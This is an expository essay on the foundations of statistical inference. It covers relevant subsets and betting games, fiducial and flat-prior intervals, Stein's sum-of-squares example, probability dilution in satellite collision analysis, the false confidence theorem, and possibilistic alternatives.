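In 1959 Robert Buehler used fair odds to build a general test, which Cousins describes as a game. Peter reports intervals with confidence level γ and must accept bets at the corresponding odds. Paula sees the same data as Peter and knows nothing more about θ. She chooses in advance which samples to bet on, and whether to bet that the interval contains θ or that it does not.

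Let A be the event that the interval contains θ, and C a set of possible samples. C is a relevant subset if there is a fixed margin c > 0 such that either

P_θ(A | C) ≥ γ + c for every θ, or P_θ(A | C) ≤ γ − c for every θ

C has positive bias in the first case, where Paula should bet on the interval, and negative bias in the second, where she should bet against it. C is only semi-relevant if coverage is above γ at every θ, or below γ at every θ, but the difference can be arbitrarily small. In the uniform example, the samples with r below 1/4 are a relevant subset with negative bias, because the 50% intervals contain θ in only 14% of them, whatever θ is.

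There can be relevant subsets without an ancillary statistic. Suppose a voltage cannot be negative, and Peter reports x + 1.645 as a 95% upper limit. Paula bets against the limit whenever the reading is negative. If θ is below 1.645, the coverage in those samples is

1 − 0.05/Φ(−θ)

and for larger θ it is zero. Its highest value is 90%, at θ = 0. At 19 to 1, Paula wins $19 at least one time in ten and otherwise loses $1, so she gains at least $1 per bet on average. If she bets only on readings below −1.645, she wins every time, because the upper limit is then negative. She can also make money from readings that look unremarkable. Among all readings below 0.7, coverage is at most 93.4%.

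This result depends on the bound on θ. If θ could be negative, the formula's value would approach 95% as θ fell, and the negative readings would be only semi-relevant.

A method can also pass the test without giving better intervals. If Peter added 3.14159 to every interval, coverage at that θ would be 100% in any set of samples, so no subset could have negative bias at every θ. Cousins makes this point about published methods that replace an implausibly low limit with a fixed minimum. These methods have 100% coverage for some small values of the parameter, so they pass the test, but their conditional coverage at other values may be just as poor.

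### What proper and improper priors guarantee

Suppose each of Peter's intervals has posterior probability γ under some proper prior. If we draw θ from this prior and then the data from the model, the intervals contain θ in a proportion γ of the cases with any particular data, and therefore in a proportion γ of the cases in any set C. This proportion is an average of P_θ(A | C) over values of θ. The average cannot equal γ if these probabilities are all above γ or all below it, so C cannot be even semi-relevant. Cousins credits Donald Pierce and G. K. Robinson with extending the result to games in which Paula can vary her stakes. Robinson also defined these properties systematically and applied the idea to point estimates in *Conditional Properties of Statistical Procedures* (1979).

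This guarantee is weaker than it may sound. The N(0,1) posterior interval x/2 ± 1.386 has no relevant subsets, although it contains the true voltage only 41% of the time when that voltage is 3. Paula cannot exploit this low coverage without knowing that θ is near 3, because the interval does better than its stated level when θ is near 0. An interval that ignores the meter and always runs from −1.96 to 1.96 also has no relevant subsets, because its coverage in every set of samples is 100% if θ is inside it and 0% if θ is outside.

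With an improper prior, we can't take the average over θ, and the result depends on the model. Buehler (1977), in *On the Nonexistence of Relevant Subsets in Location Models*, proved that fiducial regions have no relevant subsets in a location model whose errors have a finite mean. These regions are also the posterior regions under a flat prior. The proof averages over θ between −R and R, as a proper uniform prior would, and lets R grow. The errors from the two ends of the range stay bounded, so they become negligible relative to the total. The theorem covers both N(x,1) for the meter and the uniform posterior for two readings.

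Outside location models, an improper prior can give limits with the wrong coverage. For two exponential lifetimes, a flat prior on the mean gives 95% lower limits that are below the true mean only 80% of the time, whatever the mean is. The whole set of possible samples is therefore a relevant subset, and Paula can bet against every limit.

### Student's t with two observations

Student's intervals for a normal mean with unknown variance have exact coverage and are also posterior intervals under an improper prior. With two readings, the 50% interval is again the interval between them, x̄ ± h, where x̄ is their average and h is half the distance between them. Buehler and A. P. Feddersen found in 1963 that this interval has a relevant subset.

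*The Conditional Level of Student's t Test* (Brown, 1967) describes an earlier result that coverage is above 51.8%, whatever the mean and variance, among samples whose average is small relative to the distance between the readings. Brown raised the figure to 2/3 by selecting samples in which |x̄| is at most (1 + √2)h, or about 2.41h.

The figure is easy to check when the true mean is zero. If we plot x̄ horizontally and h vertically, the direction from the origin to the point is uniformly distributed over the upper 180 degrees. The interval contains zero when |x̄| is at most h, which corresponds to the 90 degrees around the vertical. Brown's condition selects the 135 degrees around the vertical, so coverage is 90/135 = 2/3. The condition removes samples in which the readings are close together, whose short intervals often miss the mean. Brown showed that coverage in the subset is never lower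 for other means, and that similar subsets exist at every confidence level and sample size. For the 95% interval from two readings, a suitable subset has coverage of at least 97.4%.

Relabeling the interval as 67% whenever the sample falls in this subset would be a mistake. Zero has no special role in the problem, and we could measure the average from any other fixed value and get a different subset with the same property. If we could choose that value after seeing the data, we could set it equal to x̄ and put any sample in such a subset. We would then relabel every 50% interval as 67%, which would be wrong because only half of them contain the mean. Brown doubted that the result would lead to better procedures.

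The bias is also in the less worrying direction. Robinson (1976) proved in *Properties of Students t and of the Behrens-Fisher Solution* that Student's intervals have no negatively biased relevant subsets. Paula can profit by betting on the intervals, but no strategy of betting against them makes money at every mean and variance. Cousins reports that specialists came to regard the absence of such subsets as about the right requirement, since many reasonable procedures fail anything stricter.

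### Two means with unequal variances

A method chosen to meet this requirement may not have accurate coverage. The best-known example is the Behrens–Fisher problem of comparing two normal means when the variances are unknown and possibly unequal. The fiducial solution gives each mean its own t distribution and derives the distribution of the difference from these. Its coverage can be well above the stated level in small samples. Welch instead made the width of the interval depend on the ratio of the sample variances, so that coverage would be close to the stated level whatever the true variances were.

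In 1956 Fisher attacked Welch's solution by considering only samples with equal sample variances. Take seven observations in each sample. Subtract the true difference in means from the observed one and divide by the estimated standard error. Among samples with equal sample variances, the result has a t distribution with 12 degrees of freedom, multiplied by

(σ₁² + σ₂²)/(2σ₁σ₂)

This factor is 1 if the true variances are equal and larger otherwise. A 90% interval therefore has to extend at least 1.78 standard errors each way, the value for t with 12 degrees of freedom. The published tables for Welch's solution gave 1.74, so among these samples Welch's interval misses the true difference nearly 11% of the time or more, whatever the true variances are.

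Robinson proved that the fiducial intervals have no negatively biased relevant subsets, and reported that their coverage is always above the stated level. A statistician who wants accurate coverage over all samples will prefer Welch's solution, and one who wants protection from Paula will prefer the fiducial one. Fisher's objection is correct, but the shortfall in his example is less than one percentage point when the true variances are equal. That seems a small price compared with the 4.6 points of excess coverage that the fiducial solution can have in very small samples. (The simpler version of Welch's method in common software uses 12 degrees of freedom when the sample variances are equal, so with equal true variances the shortfall in Fisher's example disappears.)

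### A ratio of two means

In the Fieller–Creasy problem, named after E. C. Fieller and Monica Creasy, an exact 95% procedure sometimes reports every possible value. Suppose y₁ and y₂ are readings of two voltages μ₁ and μ₂, with independent N(0,1) errors, and we want the ratio ψ = μ₁/μ₂. The quantity (y₁ − ψy₂)/√(1 + ψ²) has the distribution N(0,1) at every ψ, so the values of ψ that satisfy

(y₁ − ψy₂)² ≤ 3.84(1 + ψ²)

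form an exact 95% confidence set. Its shape depends on the readings.

| Readings y₁, y₂ | 95% set for the ratio |
|---|---|
| 3, 4 | 0.25 to 1.73 |
| 3, 1 | everything below −2.77 or above 0.66 |
| 1, 1 | the whole line |

The set is the whole line whenever y₁² + y₂² is at most 3.84. It then always contains the ratio, so these samples are a relevant subset with positive bias, and coverage must be lower in the other samples. When both true voltages are close to zero, about 85% of samples give the whole line, and the remaining sets contain the ratio only 66% of the time.

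The sets also can't be turned into a confidence distribution, because a distribution function has to rise from 0 to 1 without falling. For readings of 1 and 1, the function Φ((ψy₂ − y₁)/√(1 + ψ²)) starts at 0.16 for very negative ψ, falls to 0.08 at ψ = −1, and then rises only to 0.84. Creasy instead gave μ₁ and μ₂ independent normal fiducial distributions centred on the readings and derived the distribution of their ratio. This always produces a proper distribution with bounded central intervals, but the coverage of those intervals is no longer guaranteed.

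The loss is unavoidable because, when μ₂ is close to zero, small changes in it can change the ratio enormously while hardly affecting the distribution of the readings. Leon Gleser and Jiunn Hwang proved in 1987 that, in problems of this kind, no procedure whose intervals are always bounded can guarantee any positive level of coverage. The whole line is therefore a reasonable report from someone who must guarantee coverage for every value of μ₂, but it is a poor summary for someone who knows that μ₂ is not close to zero.

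### Weighting coverage by plausible parameter values

In *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician*, Rubin (2019) recalls Neyman telling him in the 1970s that conditioning on ancillary statistics was essentially impossible to define correctly, and proposes a compromise. The statistician lists possible true values of the parameter and simulates many data sets from each. For each value, they record the procedure's coverage and the proportion of simulated data sets that closely match the observed one. Coverage matters most at values with high match rates, since the others could hardly have produced the observed data.

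For a meter reading of 2, we can count a simulated reading as a match if it is between 1.5 and 2.5.

| True θ | Matching readings | Coverage of x/2 ± 1.386 | Coverage of x ± 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 99.4% | 95% |
| 1 | 24% | 96.2% | 95% |
| 2 | 38% | 78.0% | 95% |
| 3 | 24% | 41.0% | 95% |
| 4 | 6% | 11.0% | 95% |

By this standard, x ± 1.96 is clearly better for this reading. Rubin's method does not require good coverage at values the data have made implausible. It also counts coverage far above 95% at plausible values as a defect, because a shorter interval would probably be enough. Unlike a Bayesian analysis, Rubin's method does not weight the values by a prior.

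However, the coverage at each value is still calculated from all the data sets simulated from it, including those that don't match. In the uniform example, the interval between the readings has 50% coverage at every θ, so it passes the method's check even for the readings 0.99 and 1.01, where the relevant figure is 2%. If we used only the matching data sets and the match were exact, the interval would be the same for all of them, and its coverage at any given θ would be either 0% or 100%.

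### Confidence as a market price

Pawitan and colleagues ask when a confidence level can apply to the observed interval itself. They call the confidence level epistemic if someone can use it as a betting price without risk of a Dutch Book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. In the usual argument for Bayesian probability, a person can avoid a Dutch Book just by setting prices that are consistent with each other. Pawitan and colleagues add a market of well-informed bettors. Suppose a bet that pays $1 if a candidate wins has a market price of $0.25, and someone sells it for $0.10. Anyone can buy the bet and resell it in the market for a certain profit of $0.15, even if the seller's own prices are consistent.

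The main example uses two readings, each equally likely to be θ − 1, θ or θ + 1, where θ is a whole number. The interval from the smaller reading to the larger contains θ with probability 7/9, or about 78%, which suggests a price of $0.78 for a bet that pays $1 if the interval contains θ. But readings of 3 and 5 are possible only if θ = 4, so the bet is then worth $1, and someone who sells it for $0.78 loses $0.22. When the readings are equal, the correct price is about $0.33. Calculating the probability separately for each distance between the readings gives the right price in both cases.

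To find such prices in general, Pawitan and colleagues divide a confidence density based on one statistic by that statistic's likelihood. They call the result an implied prior and multiply it by the likelihood of the full data. In a location model the implied prior is constant, so the method gives the flat-prior posterior, which has the correct coverage given the ancillary differences between the observations.

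Pawitan and colleagues also state a theorem that this kind of distribution has no relevant subsets, and say that it extends Robinson's result for proper priors to improper ones. The theorem cannot hold that generally, because with a flat prior on the mean lifetime of two bulbs, the central 90% posterior interval is bounded and contains the true mean only 79.9% of the time at every value of the mean. The proof divides a relevant subset into small cells and concludes that at least one cell must be relevant, but the cell that produces the bias may differ from one parameter value to another. They acknowledge that their theorem does not cover Student's t and attribute this to the unbounded range of the unknown variance, but the bulb example has only one unknown parameter. Buehler's theorem still supports their conclusion for location models.

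### Competing ways to condition

Bettors can settle on a price only if they agree on what to condition on, and there may be more than one candidate. Suppose we have ten pairs of measurements (x, y). Both x and y are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation ρ is unknown. The distribution of the x values alone does not depend on ρ, so the x values are ancillary. The y values are ancillary for the same reason. We can't condition on both, because together they are the entire data set.

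Given the x values, Σxy is normal with mean ρΣx² and variance (1 − ρ²)Σx², which gives an exact 95% interval for ρ. The same argument with the y values gives a second interval. Suppose Σx² = 20, Σy² = 5 and Σxy = 4.

| Values held fixed | 95% interval for ρ |
|---|---|
| The ten x values | −0.23 to 0.56 |
| The ten y values | −0.07 to 0.98 |

Both intervals have exactly 95% coverage at every ρ, conditional on an ancillary statistic, but they give very different impressions of how strong the correlation might be. One could reject both because they use more than the minimal sufficient statistic, which consists of Σxy and Σx² + Σy². But Debabrata Basu constructed examples with count data in which competing ancillaries remain even after reducing the data to the minimal sufficient statistic. Pawitan and colleagues accept that the market has no unambiguous price in such cases.

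Relevant subsets don't resolve the choice either. Cousins notes that a sample can belong to two overlapping subsets whose biases differ in size or even in sign. A subset can also meet the formal definition without being a natural group of cases. *Coverage Is Not Ordering* (2026) looks for relevant subsets in a problem with discrepant measurements. The simplest candidates, samples with only high or only low values of an ancillary statistic, do not qualify across the whole range of the parameter. A subset that combines extremely low values with very high ones appears to qualify, but the paper treats it only as supporting evidence because conditioning on it is less natural.

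### Bowater's objections to performance checks

Russell Bowater rejects performance in repeated use as the standard for judging a method, for two reasons. First, any such check averages over cases that may be very unlike the one at hand. *The fiducial-Bayes fusion* concludes that it will usually be easy to justify a difference between a probability stated after seeing the data and the corresponding coverage rate. Second, Bowater (2025), in *Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference*, expects that checks on past or simulated data would eliminate some poor methods but that many others would pass. Bowater would instead judge a method by the quality of the analogies behind it.

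The examples with two meters and two uniform readings support the first objection. In both, however, the better figure is also a frequency, calculated over a narrower set of cases. The examples show that an overall rate can be the wrong frequency to use, but they give no reason to abandon frequencies. Without a reference class, nobody could discover by observation or simulation that a method's 95% statements are true only 80% of the time. The flat-prior lower limits for two bulbs have this defect whatever the true mean and the ratio of the two lifetimes, so the 80% figure is hard to dismiss as an average over unlike cases.

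The second objection is correct, because some procedures ignore the data and still have exact coverage. But it only means that passing a check is not enough. Failing one can still be good evidence against a method, as long as the cases in the check resemble the one at hand.

Bowater's own fiducial method also depends on a judgement that conditional frequencies can test. It keeps a pivot's distribution after the data arrive only if we judge the data irrelevant to the pivot's value. In the uniform problem, the error of the average is a pivot, and before the readings arrive it could be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. After readings of 0.51 and 1.49, it cannot be more than 0.01 from zero. Checking the average's errors among samples whose readings are also 0.98 apart would show that the original distribution no longer applies.

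## Quantities computed from the parameter, and false confidence

People who estimate a parameter often need a quantity computed from it, such as a distance calculated from two coordinates. A parameter distribution makes this easy, because we can draw values from it, compute the quantity for each draw and read off an interval. But exact coverage for the parameter does not guarantee even approximate coverage for the computed quantity.

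### The sum of a thousand squared voltages

Charles Stein published an extreme example in 1959. Suppose we measure 1,000 different voltages once each, with a meter whose errors are N(0,1). Under the fiducial distribution, which is also the flat-prior posterior, the voltages are independent and each has the distribution N(xᵢ, 1), where xᵢ is its reading. The intervals from this distribution have exact coverage for each voltage. It also has exact coverage for the whole list. For example, the 1,000-dimensional ball of radius 32.8 around the readings has probability 0.95 and contains the true list in 95% of samples.

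Now suppose we want the sum of the squared voltages, which determines the power they would deliver to identical resistors, and the true sum is 1,000. Because the errors have variance 1, a squared reading is on average 1 larger than the squared voltage, so the squared readings add up to about 2,000. To get the fiducial distribution of the sum, we add a fresh N(0,1) error to every reading and square again, which raises the total by another 1,000. If Q is the sum of the squared readings, then

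fiducial mean = Q + 1,000 and fiducial variance = 4Q + 2,000

For Q = 2,000, the fiducial distribution is centred on 3,000 with a standard deviation of 100. The true sum is 20 standard deviations below the centre.

The readings contain enough information for a much better estimate. Q − 1,000 is an unbiased estimate of the sum, with a standard deviation of about 77, and the sampling distribution of Q gives a 95% confidence interval from about 850 to 1,160.

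The error grows with the number of voltages. In the table below, the true squares average 1, and coverage is the proportion of samples in which the 95% fiducial lower limit for their sum is below the true sum.

| Number of voltages | Coverage of the 95% lower limit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 87% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 100 or more | 0%, to any practical accuracy |

A flat prior on each of 1,000 voltages strongly favours large values for the sum of their squares, because the volume of a thin shell in 1,000 dimensions grows very quickly with its radius. The implied prior density for a sum s is proportional to s⁴⁹⁹, so it is about 10¹⁵⁰ times as high at 2,000 as at 1,000.

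The problem also affects voltages that are not near zero. The fiducial distribution for one voltage drawn from N(0,100) is close to the correct posterior, but with 1,000 such voltages, the fiducial estimate of their sum of squares is about 2,000 too high, or three standard deviations.

Plante (1984), in *A reexamination of Stein's antifiducial example*, also found that with enough voltages, the same set of values can belong to two regular systems of confidence sets, one with coverage close to 0 and the other with coverage close to 1. So a set produced by an unreliable procedure could also have come from a reliable one.

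### Satellites on a collision course

Even two parameters can cause serious problems if the data are noisy. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) studied how operators judge whether two satellites will collide in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*. The unknown is the satellites' displacement at closest approach, which has two coordinates in the plane perpendicular to their relative motion. Tracking data give an estimate of each coordinate, with a normal error of standard deviation σ in the simplest case. The usual parameter distribution is normal and centred on the estimate. The satellites collide if the true displacement is shorter than their combined radius R, so the computed collision probability is the probability that this distribution gives to displacements shorter than R.

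Suppose the estimated miss distance is 5R. The computed collision probability is 1.5% when σ is 3.5R, but 0.12% when σ is 20R and 0.002% when σ is 160R. Past a certain point, worse tracking makes the satellites look safer. Aerospace engineers call this probability dilution. It happens because the distribution spreads over a larger area while the disc stays the same size.

Balch and colleagues point out that the same arithmetic would be right if the satellites' paths were themselves random. If an operator fired a badly controlled thruster on a satellite heading for a collision, a larger random push would make a miss more likely, whereas recalculating the path from worse data does not move the satellite.

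The highest possible collision probability occurs when the estimate points to a direct hit, and it is

1 − exp(−R²/2σ²)

If σ is ten times the combined radius, the computed collision probability is at most 0.5%, so the operator will always compute at least 99.5% confidence that the satellites are safe, even if they are about to collide. Uncertainties this large are normal, because satellites are a few metres across and tracking errors are usually hundreds of metres.

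Operators know these probabilities are small, so they set low alarm thresholds. A NASA team treats an approach as high risk if its computed probability is above 0.00044. When σ is much larger than R and the estimated miss distance is D, the computed probability is close to (R²/2σ²)·exp(−D²/2σ²). In a head-on collision, the exponential factor is uniform on (0,1) across repeated sets of tracking data, so the chance of flagging the collision is about 1 − 0.00044/(R²/2σ²). This formula reproduces the detection rates that Balch and colleagues found by simulation for σ/R of 10 and 20.

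| σ divided by R | Lowest possible confidence in safety | Head-on collisions detected |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.0% | 98% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 91.2% |
| 20 | 99.88% | 64.8% |
| 30 | 99.94% | 21% |
| above 33.74 | above 99.95% | none |

For a glancing collision with σ = 10R, the detection rate is almost the same, at 91.1%. If the combined radius is five metres, the threshold cannot detect any collision until the tracking error falls below about 170 metres. A lower threshold would help, but no single threshold has the same detection rate for every approach.

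### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues proved that every method that reports a distribution with a bounded density has a weakness of this kind. For any true value θ, any small α and any p below 1, there is a false statement about the parameter to which the method gives probability at least 1 − α in at least a proportion p of samples.

1. The peak height of the reported density varies from sample to sample. Choose a number η that the peak stays below with probability at least p.
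2. Draw a small region B around the true value θ, with volume α/η.
3. Whenever the peak is below η, the probability of B is at most η · α/η = α.
4. The statement "the parameter is outside B" is false, and in these samples it has probability at least 1 − α.

For a single meter reading x, the density of N(x,1) is never above 0.4, so an interval of width 0.1 around the true voltage θ never gets more than 4% probability. If θ is 1.7, the statement "θ is not between 1.65 and 1.75" is false, but N(x,1) gives it at least 96% probability for every possible reading.

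The theorem holds for any prior and sample size, although more data will shrink the region B. It applies to fiducial and confidence distributions as well as posteriors. Balch and colleagues blame additivity, the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. Poor tracking data give little reason to believe that a collision will happen, but under additivity a low probability of collision means a high probability of safety. They conclude that "the frequentists are right and the Bayesians are wrong" about probabilities for fixed unknowns.

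### Whether the affected statements matter

An obvious objection to the theorem is that the statements it covers are trivial. Nobody would ask whether a voltage lies outside a tiny interval around 1.7 without a reason to single out that value, and almost any sensible person would give a high probability to the statement that it does. The theorem proves only that such statements exist, not that any of them matter.

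The satellite example answers part of this objection, because the laws of physics pick out the small region. Martin (2019), in *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference*, accepts that some affected statements are trivial, but argues that analysts usually can't tell which of their questions are affected. Someone who writes software that reports probabilities for any hypothesis has to expect users to ask about all kinds. Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, adds that small regions can contain the truth and large ones can miss it, so without prior information a region's size should not count in its favour.

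Martin also simulated ten observations from a normal distribution with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1, so the standard deviation divided by the mean is 10. The prior was designed for estimating this ratio, yet the posterior probability that the ratio is at most 9 was usually close to 1. This happens because a ratio above 9 requires the mean to be positive but less than one ninth of the standard deviation. Ten observations determine the mean only to within about a third of a standard deviation, so such a narrow range can never get more than about 14% of the probability. The example is therefore another case of a hypothesis that covers only a small region. It still supports Martin's point about users, because "is the ratio above 9?" does not sound like a question about a tiny region.

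Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, examined several examples to see when the theorem matters in practice. The more extreme cases involved nonlinear functions of several parameters that give the same result for different parameter values, such as distances and sums of squares.

*Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* (Martin, 2024) makes this more precise for normal data with a known covariance matrix and a flat prior. Suppose the true parameter lies on the edge of a convex region, such as a disc. The tangent line at that point has the whole disc on one side. Over repeated samples, the posterior probability of the half-plane on the other side is uniform on (0,1), so it exceeds 95% in exactly 5% of samples. The area outside the disc contains this half-plane and more, so its probability is always higher.

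In Martin's example, the true displacement has length 1, equal to the standard deviation of the errors. The probability that the length exceeds 1 is above 60% for all possible data. This probability is above 95% in about 17% of samples, which is bad but much less so than for the satellites.

This argument doesn't apply to statements that a single linear function of the parameters is above or below some value. Martin had already proved in the 2023 paper on fiducial inference that these statements are safe in a broad class of symmetric models. Martin conjectures that every nonlinear hypothesis is affected at least mildly, but nobody has proved this. A flat prior errs in one direction, making it too easy to conclude that the satellites are outside the disc and too hard to conclude that they are inside. This is dangerous for an operator who wants to avoid collisions and more cautious than necessary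 for one who wants to avoid false alarms.

### The Bayesian reply

The defence is stronger for a Bayesian who believes the prior. Suppose a million approaches have σ = 10R, and the true displacements are spread evenly over a disc of radius 100R. One displacement in 10,000 is shorter than R, so there are 100 collisions. NASA's threshold flags about 49,000 approaches, including 91 of the collisions. Collisions make up 0.19% of the flagged approaches, which matches the average collision probability computed for those approaches. The 99.5% confidence in safety is also correct in the sense of prior-averaged calibration, because most approaches with that figure are safe.

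So the computed probabilities correctly give the fraction of similar-looking approaches that end in a collision, but not the fraction of collisions that the operator would have predicted. If the tracking were four times worse, no approach would reach the threshold and the operator would miss all 100 collisions. Both fractions matter to an operator, and one who knew how bad a collision is compared with a manoeuvre could lower the threshold. That decision would still rest on the assumption that displacements are spread evenly.

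Martin gives a general form of this protection. The posterior probability of a statement, averaged over data generated from the prior and model, equals its prior probability. By Markov's inequality, the posterior probability exceeds 1/α times the prior probability in at most a proportion α of cases. If the prior probability of a collision is 1 in 10,000, the posterior probability exceeds 1% in at most 1% of approaches. This is reassuring if collisions are that rare, but if the prior is only a convenient default, the same inequality makes alarms rare without good reason.

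### Beliefs that need not add up to one

Martin and Chuanhai Liu propose a standard that rules out false confidence. Suppose a method assigns a degree of belief b_x(A) to each statement A after seeing data x. The method is valid if

P_θ(b_X(A) ≥ 1 − α) ≤ α

for every α, every A and every θ that makes A false. A false statement can then get 95% belief in at most 5% of samples. Probability distributions with a density cannot meet this standard. If θ₀ is the true value, they always give probability 1 to the false statement "θ is not exactly θ₀".

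Martin's more recent construction, a possibilistic inferential model, starts by scoring each value of θ. The score π_x(θ) is the probability, if θ were true, of data that fit θ at least as badly as the observed data do. Fit here means the likelihood of θ divided by the highest likelihood of any value. For a single meter reading, the score is

π_x(θ) = 2(1 − Φ(|x − θ|))

which is the ordinary two-sided p-value. It equals 1 at θ = x and falls towards 0 on both sides. The plausibility of a statement is the highest score among the values that make it true, and the belief in it is one minus the plausibility of its negation. Because we take a maximum instead of adding up area, the size of a region has no direct effect.

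The proof of validity has two steps. First, if A is false, the true value θ satisfies "not A", so the plausibility of "not A" is at least π_x(θ), and the belief in A is at most 1 − π_x(θ). Second, the score π_x(θ) at the true value is uniform on (0,1) over repeated readings, so it is 0.05 or below in only 5% of them. In the other 95%, the belief in every false statement is below 0.95, so the guarantee holds even if someone chooses the statement after seeing the data.

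For a reading of 2, the results compare with N(2,1) as follows.

| Statement | Probability under N(2,1) | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ is between 0.04 and 3.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| θ is above 0 | 0.977 | 0.954 | 1 |
| θ is below 0 | 0.023 | 0 | 0.046 |
| θ is above 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| θ is not between 1.65 and 1.75 | 0.962 | 0.20 | 1 |

The last row shows the benefit: the false statement that always had at least 96% probability now gets little belief. The drawback is clearest in the fourth row, where N(2,1) gives even odds that θ is above 2 but the possibilistic model allows any probability from 0 to 1. Someone who has to set a price for a bet, or calculate the average loss from a decision, would learn nothing from that range. Even the belief that θ is above 0 is slightly lower than it would need to be if this were the only question.

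A method can also be valid without being useful. Martin notes that a method that gives every uncertain statement belief 0 and plausibility 1 is valid whatever the data. Exact coverage has a similar problem, since a roll of a die can achieve it. In both cases, a partial remedy is to also require that the method use the data efficiently.

For satellites, Balch and colleagues recommend a simpler valid method based on confidence regions. The operator draws an ellipsoid around each satellite's estimated position, extending four standard deviations in every direction, and manoeuvres whenever the two ellipsoids overlap. If the tracking errors are normal and unbiased, this keeps the collision rate below 0.23%, but it could require many manoeuvres. If the errors for both satellites have a standard deviation of 200 metres in each direction, any estimated miss distance below 1.6 kilometres would trigger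 one. Balch and colleagues therefore advise operators to collect more tracking data first if there is time.

### A separate confidence distribution for the distance

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, agreed that the usual collision probabilities mislead, but argued against giving up probability distributions. They attributed the problem to deriving the distribution of the displacement's length from a joint distribution for its two coordinates, so they built a confidence distribution for the length directly from the data.

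Let δ be the true distance and D the estimated one. Write Γ₂(t, λ) for the probability that a noncentral chi-squared variable with two degrees of freedom and noncentrality λ is at most t. The two distribution functions for δ are

flat prior: B(δ) = Γ₂(δ²/σ², D²/σ²)

confidence: C(δ) = 1 − Γ₂(D²/σ², δ²/σ²)

The first formula treats δ as random around the estimate. The second uses the sampling distribution of the estimate around δ, so the formula's value at the true distance is uniformly distributed, as the definition of a confidence distribution requires.

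In their example, the combined radius is 2.00, the true distance is 1.99 (a bare collision), σ is 2.5 and D is 5. The flat-prior 90% interval runs from 2.01 to 9.57, just missing the true distance, while the confidence interval runs from 0.00 to 8.63. The flat prior gives a collision probability of 5%, and the confidence distribution gives 22% confidence in a collision. This is only one sample, but Cunen and colleagues also simulated 100,000 data sets at each of several noise levels. As the noise increased, the flat prior gave high confidence in safety more and more often, while the confidence distribution gave over 95% confidence in safety in only about 5% of the data sets.

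The next table again uses an estimated miss distance of 5R and adds the plausibility of a collision, calculated from the possibilistic model for the displacement.

| σ divided by R | Flat-prior probability of collision | Confidence in collision | Plausibility of collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.21% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| 3.5 | 1.5% | 38% | 52% |
| 20 | 0.12% | 97% | 98% |
| 160 | 0.002% | 99.95% | 99.97% |

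Neither of the last two columns shows any dilution. But 97% confidence in a collision is a strange conclusion from almost uninformative tracking data, and nearly all of it is confidence that the distance is exactly zero. When σ is much larger than both R and the true distance, the confidence in a collision is practically a random number between 0 and 1, whether or not the satellites will collide. It is still calibrated, since it then exceeds 95% only about 5% of the time, but treating a value of 97% as a 97% chance of collision would be a mistake. The possibilistic model describes the evidence much better, because it gives a similar number only as an upper limit, together with a belief in collision of zero.

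Cunen and colleagues say that confidence distributions are free of false confidence "at least with respect to all interval statements". An interval that misses the true distance lies entirely on one side of it, so its confidence cannot exceed that of the whole side, which is calibrated. This argument does not cover the statement that the distance is outside some interval. The false confidence theorem still applies to that statement, so the qualification is necessary.

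Martin replied that the argument concerns only confidence limits, since ordinary probability calculations can destroy the confidence property. Each new quantity therefore needs its own distribution built from the data. Hjort and Schweder accept this and have warned against seeking joint confidence distributions for several parameters. Their approach works well when the analyst knows in advance which quantity matters, as satellite operators do. But the analyst can no longer use one distribution for every quantity, which was the main reason for wanting a distribution instead of a set of intervals.

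### Turning possibilities back into probabilities

Martin has since looked for the probability distribution that keeps as much of the possibilistic model's reliability as possible. The method in *No-prior Bayes reIMagined* (Martin, 2026) is to draw a level α uniformly between 0 and 1, find the confidence region of all values with a score of at least α, and then draw a point uniformly from the edge of that region. For a meter reading of 2, the edge is two points equally far from 2, and the drawn point has exactly the distribution N(2,1).

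The resulting distribution never gives a statement more probability than its plausibility, and it is as spread out as this condition allows. In symmetric models such as location families, the fiducial distribution also has these properties. In other models, the method can give a new distribution whose credible regions have exact coverage if they follow the order of the scores. There may be more than one such distribution. For seven exponential lifetimes that total 14, Martin compares three, which are very similar but not identical.

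The false confidence theorem implies that none of them can be valid for every statement. For the satellites, the method again gives the normal distribution centred on the estimated displacement, which leads to probability dilution. Martin showed a milder case with nine spins of a roulette wheel. The fiducial distribution for the mean angle agrees with the possibilistic model. When both are converted to the cosine of the angle, the possibilistic model still peaks at the best estimate of 0.63, but the fiducial distribution peaks close to the upper limit of 1.

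### Two sums that reverse the ranking

Stein's example also shows why we can't rank parameter distributions without saying what they are for. Suppose all 1,000 true voltages are 1, so their sum and the sum of their squares are both 1,000. One analyst uses a flat prior for each voltage and another uses N(0,1). The table gives the typical centre and standard deviation of each analyst's distribution.

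| Quantity (true value) | Flat prior | N(0,1) prior |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the voltages (1,000) | 1,000 ± 32 | 500 ± 22 |
| Sum of their squares (1,000) | 3,000 ± 100 | 1,000 ± 39 |

Each prior is accurate for only one of the two sums. The flat prior is off by 20 standard deviations for the second sum, and the N(0,1) prior is off by 22 for the first. The priors perform similarly for a single voltage, where their 95% intervals have coverage of 95.0% and 96.2%.

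A Bayesian who suspected that the voltages were similar could use a prior with an unknown common mean and spread, and would get both sums about right. But they would have to justify this assumption about how the voltages are related. The new posterior would also still give misleading probabilities for some other quantities, because the false confidence theorem applies to it too.

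## Distances between distributions and scores against the true value

The ranking of two parameter distributions can change with the quantity of interest. One option is to compare whole distributions using a single number. A distance compares two distributions with each other, and a scoring rule compares one distribution with the true value.

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same statement. If they have densities p and q, it is half the area between the two curves:

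TV = ½ ∫ |p(θ) − q(θ)| dθ

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no values in common. For a meter reading of 2, the fiducial distribution N(2, 1) and the posterior N(1, 1/2) differ most in the probability that θ is between −1.64 and 1.64. The fiducial probability is 0.36 and the posterior probability is 0.82, so the distance is 0.46.

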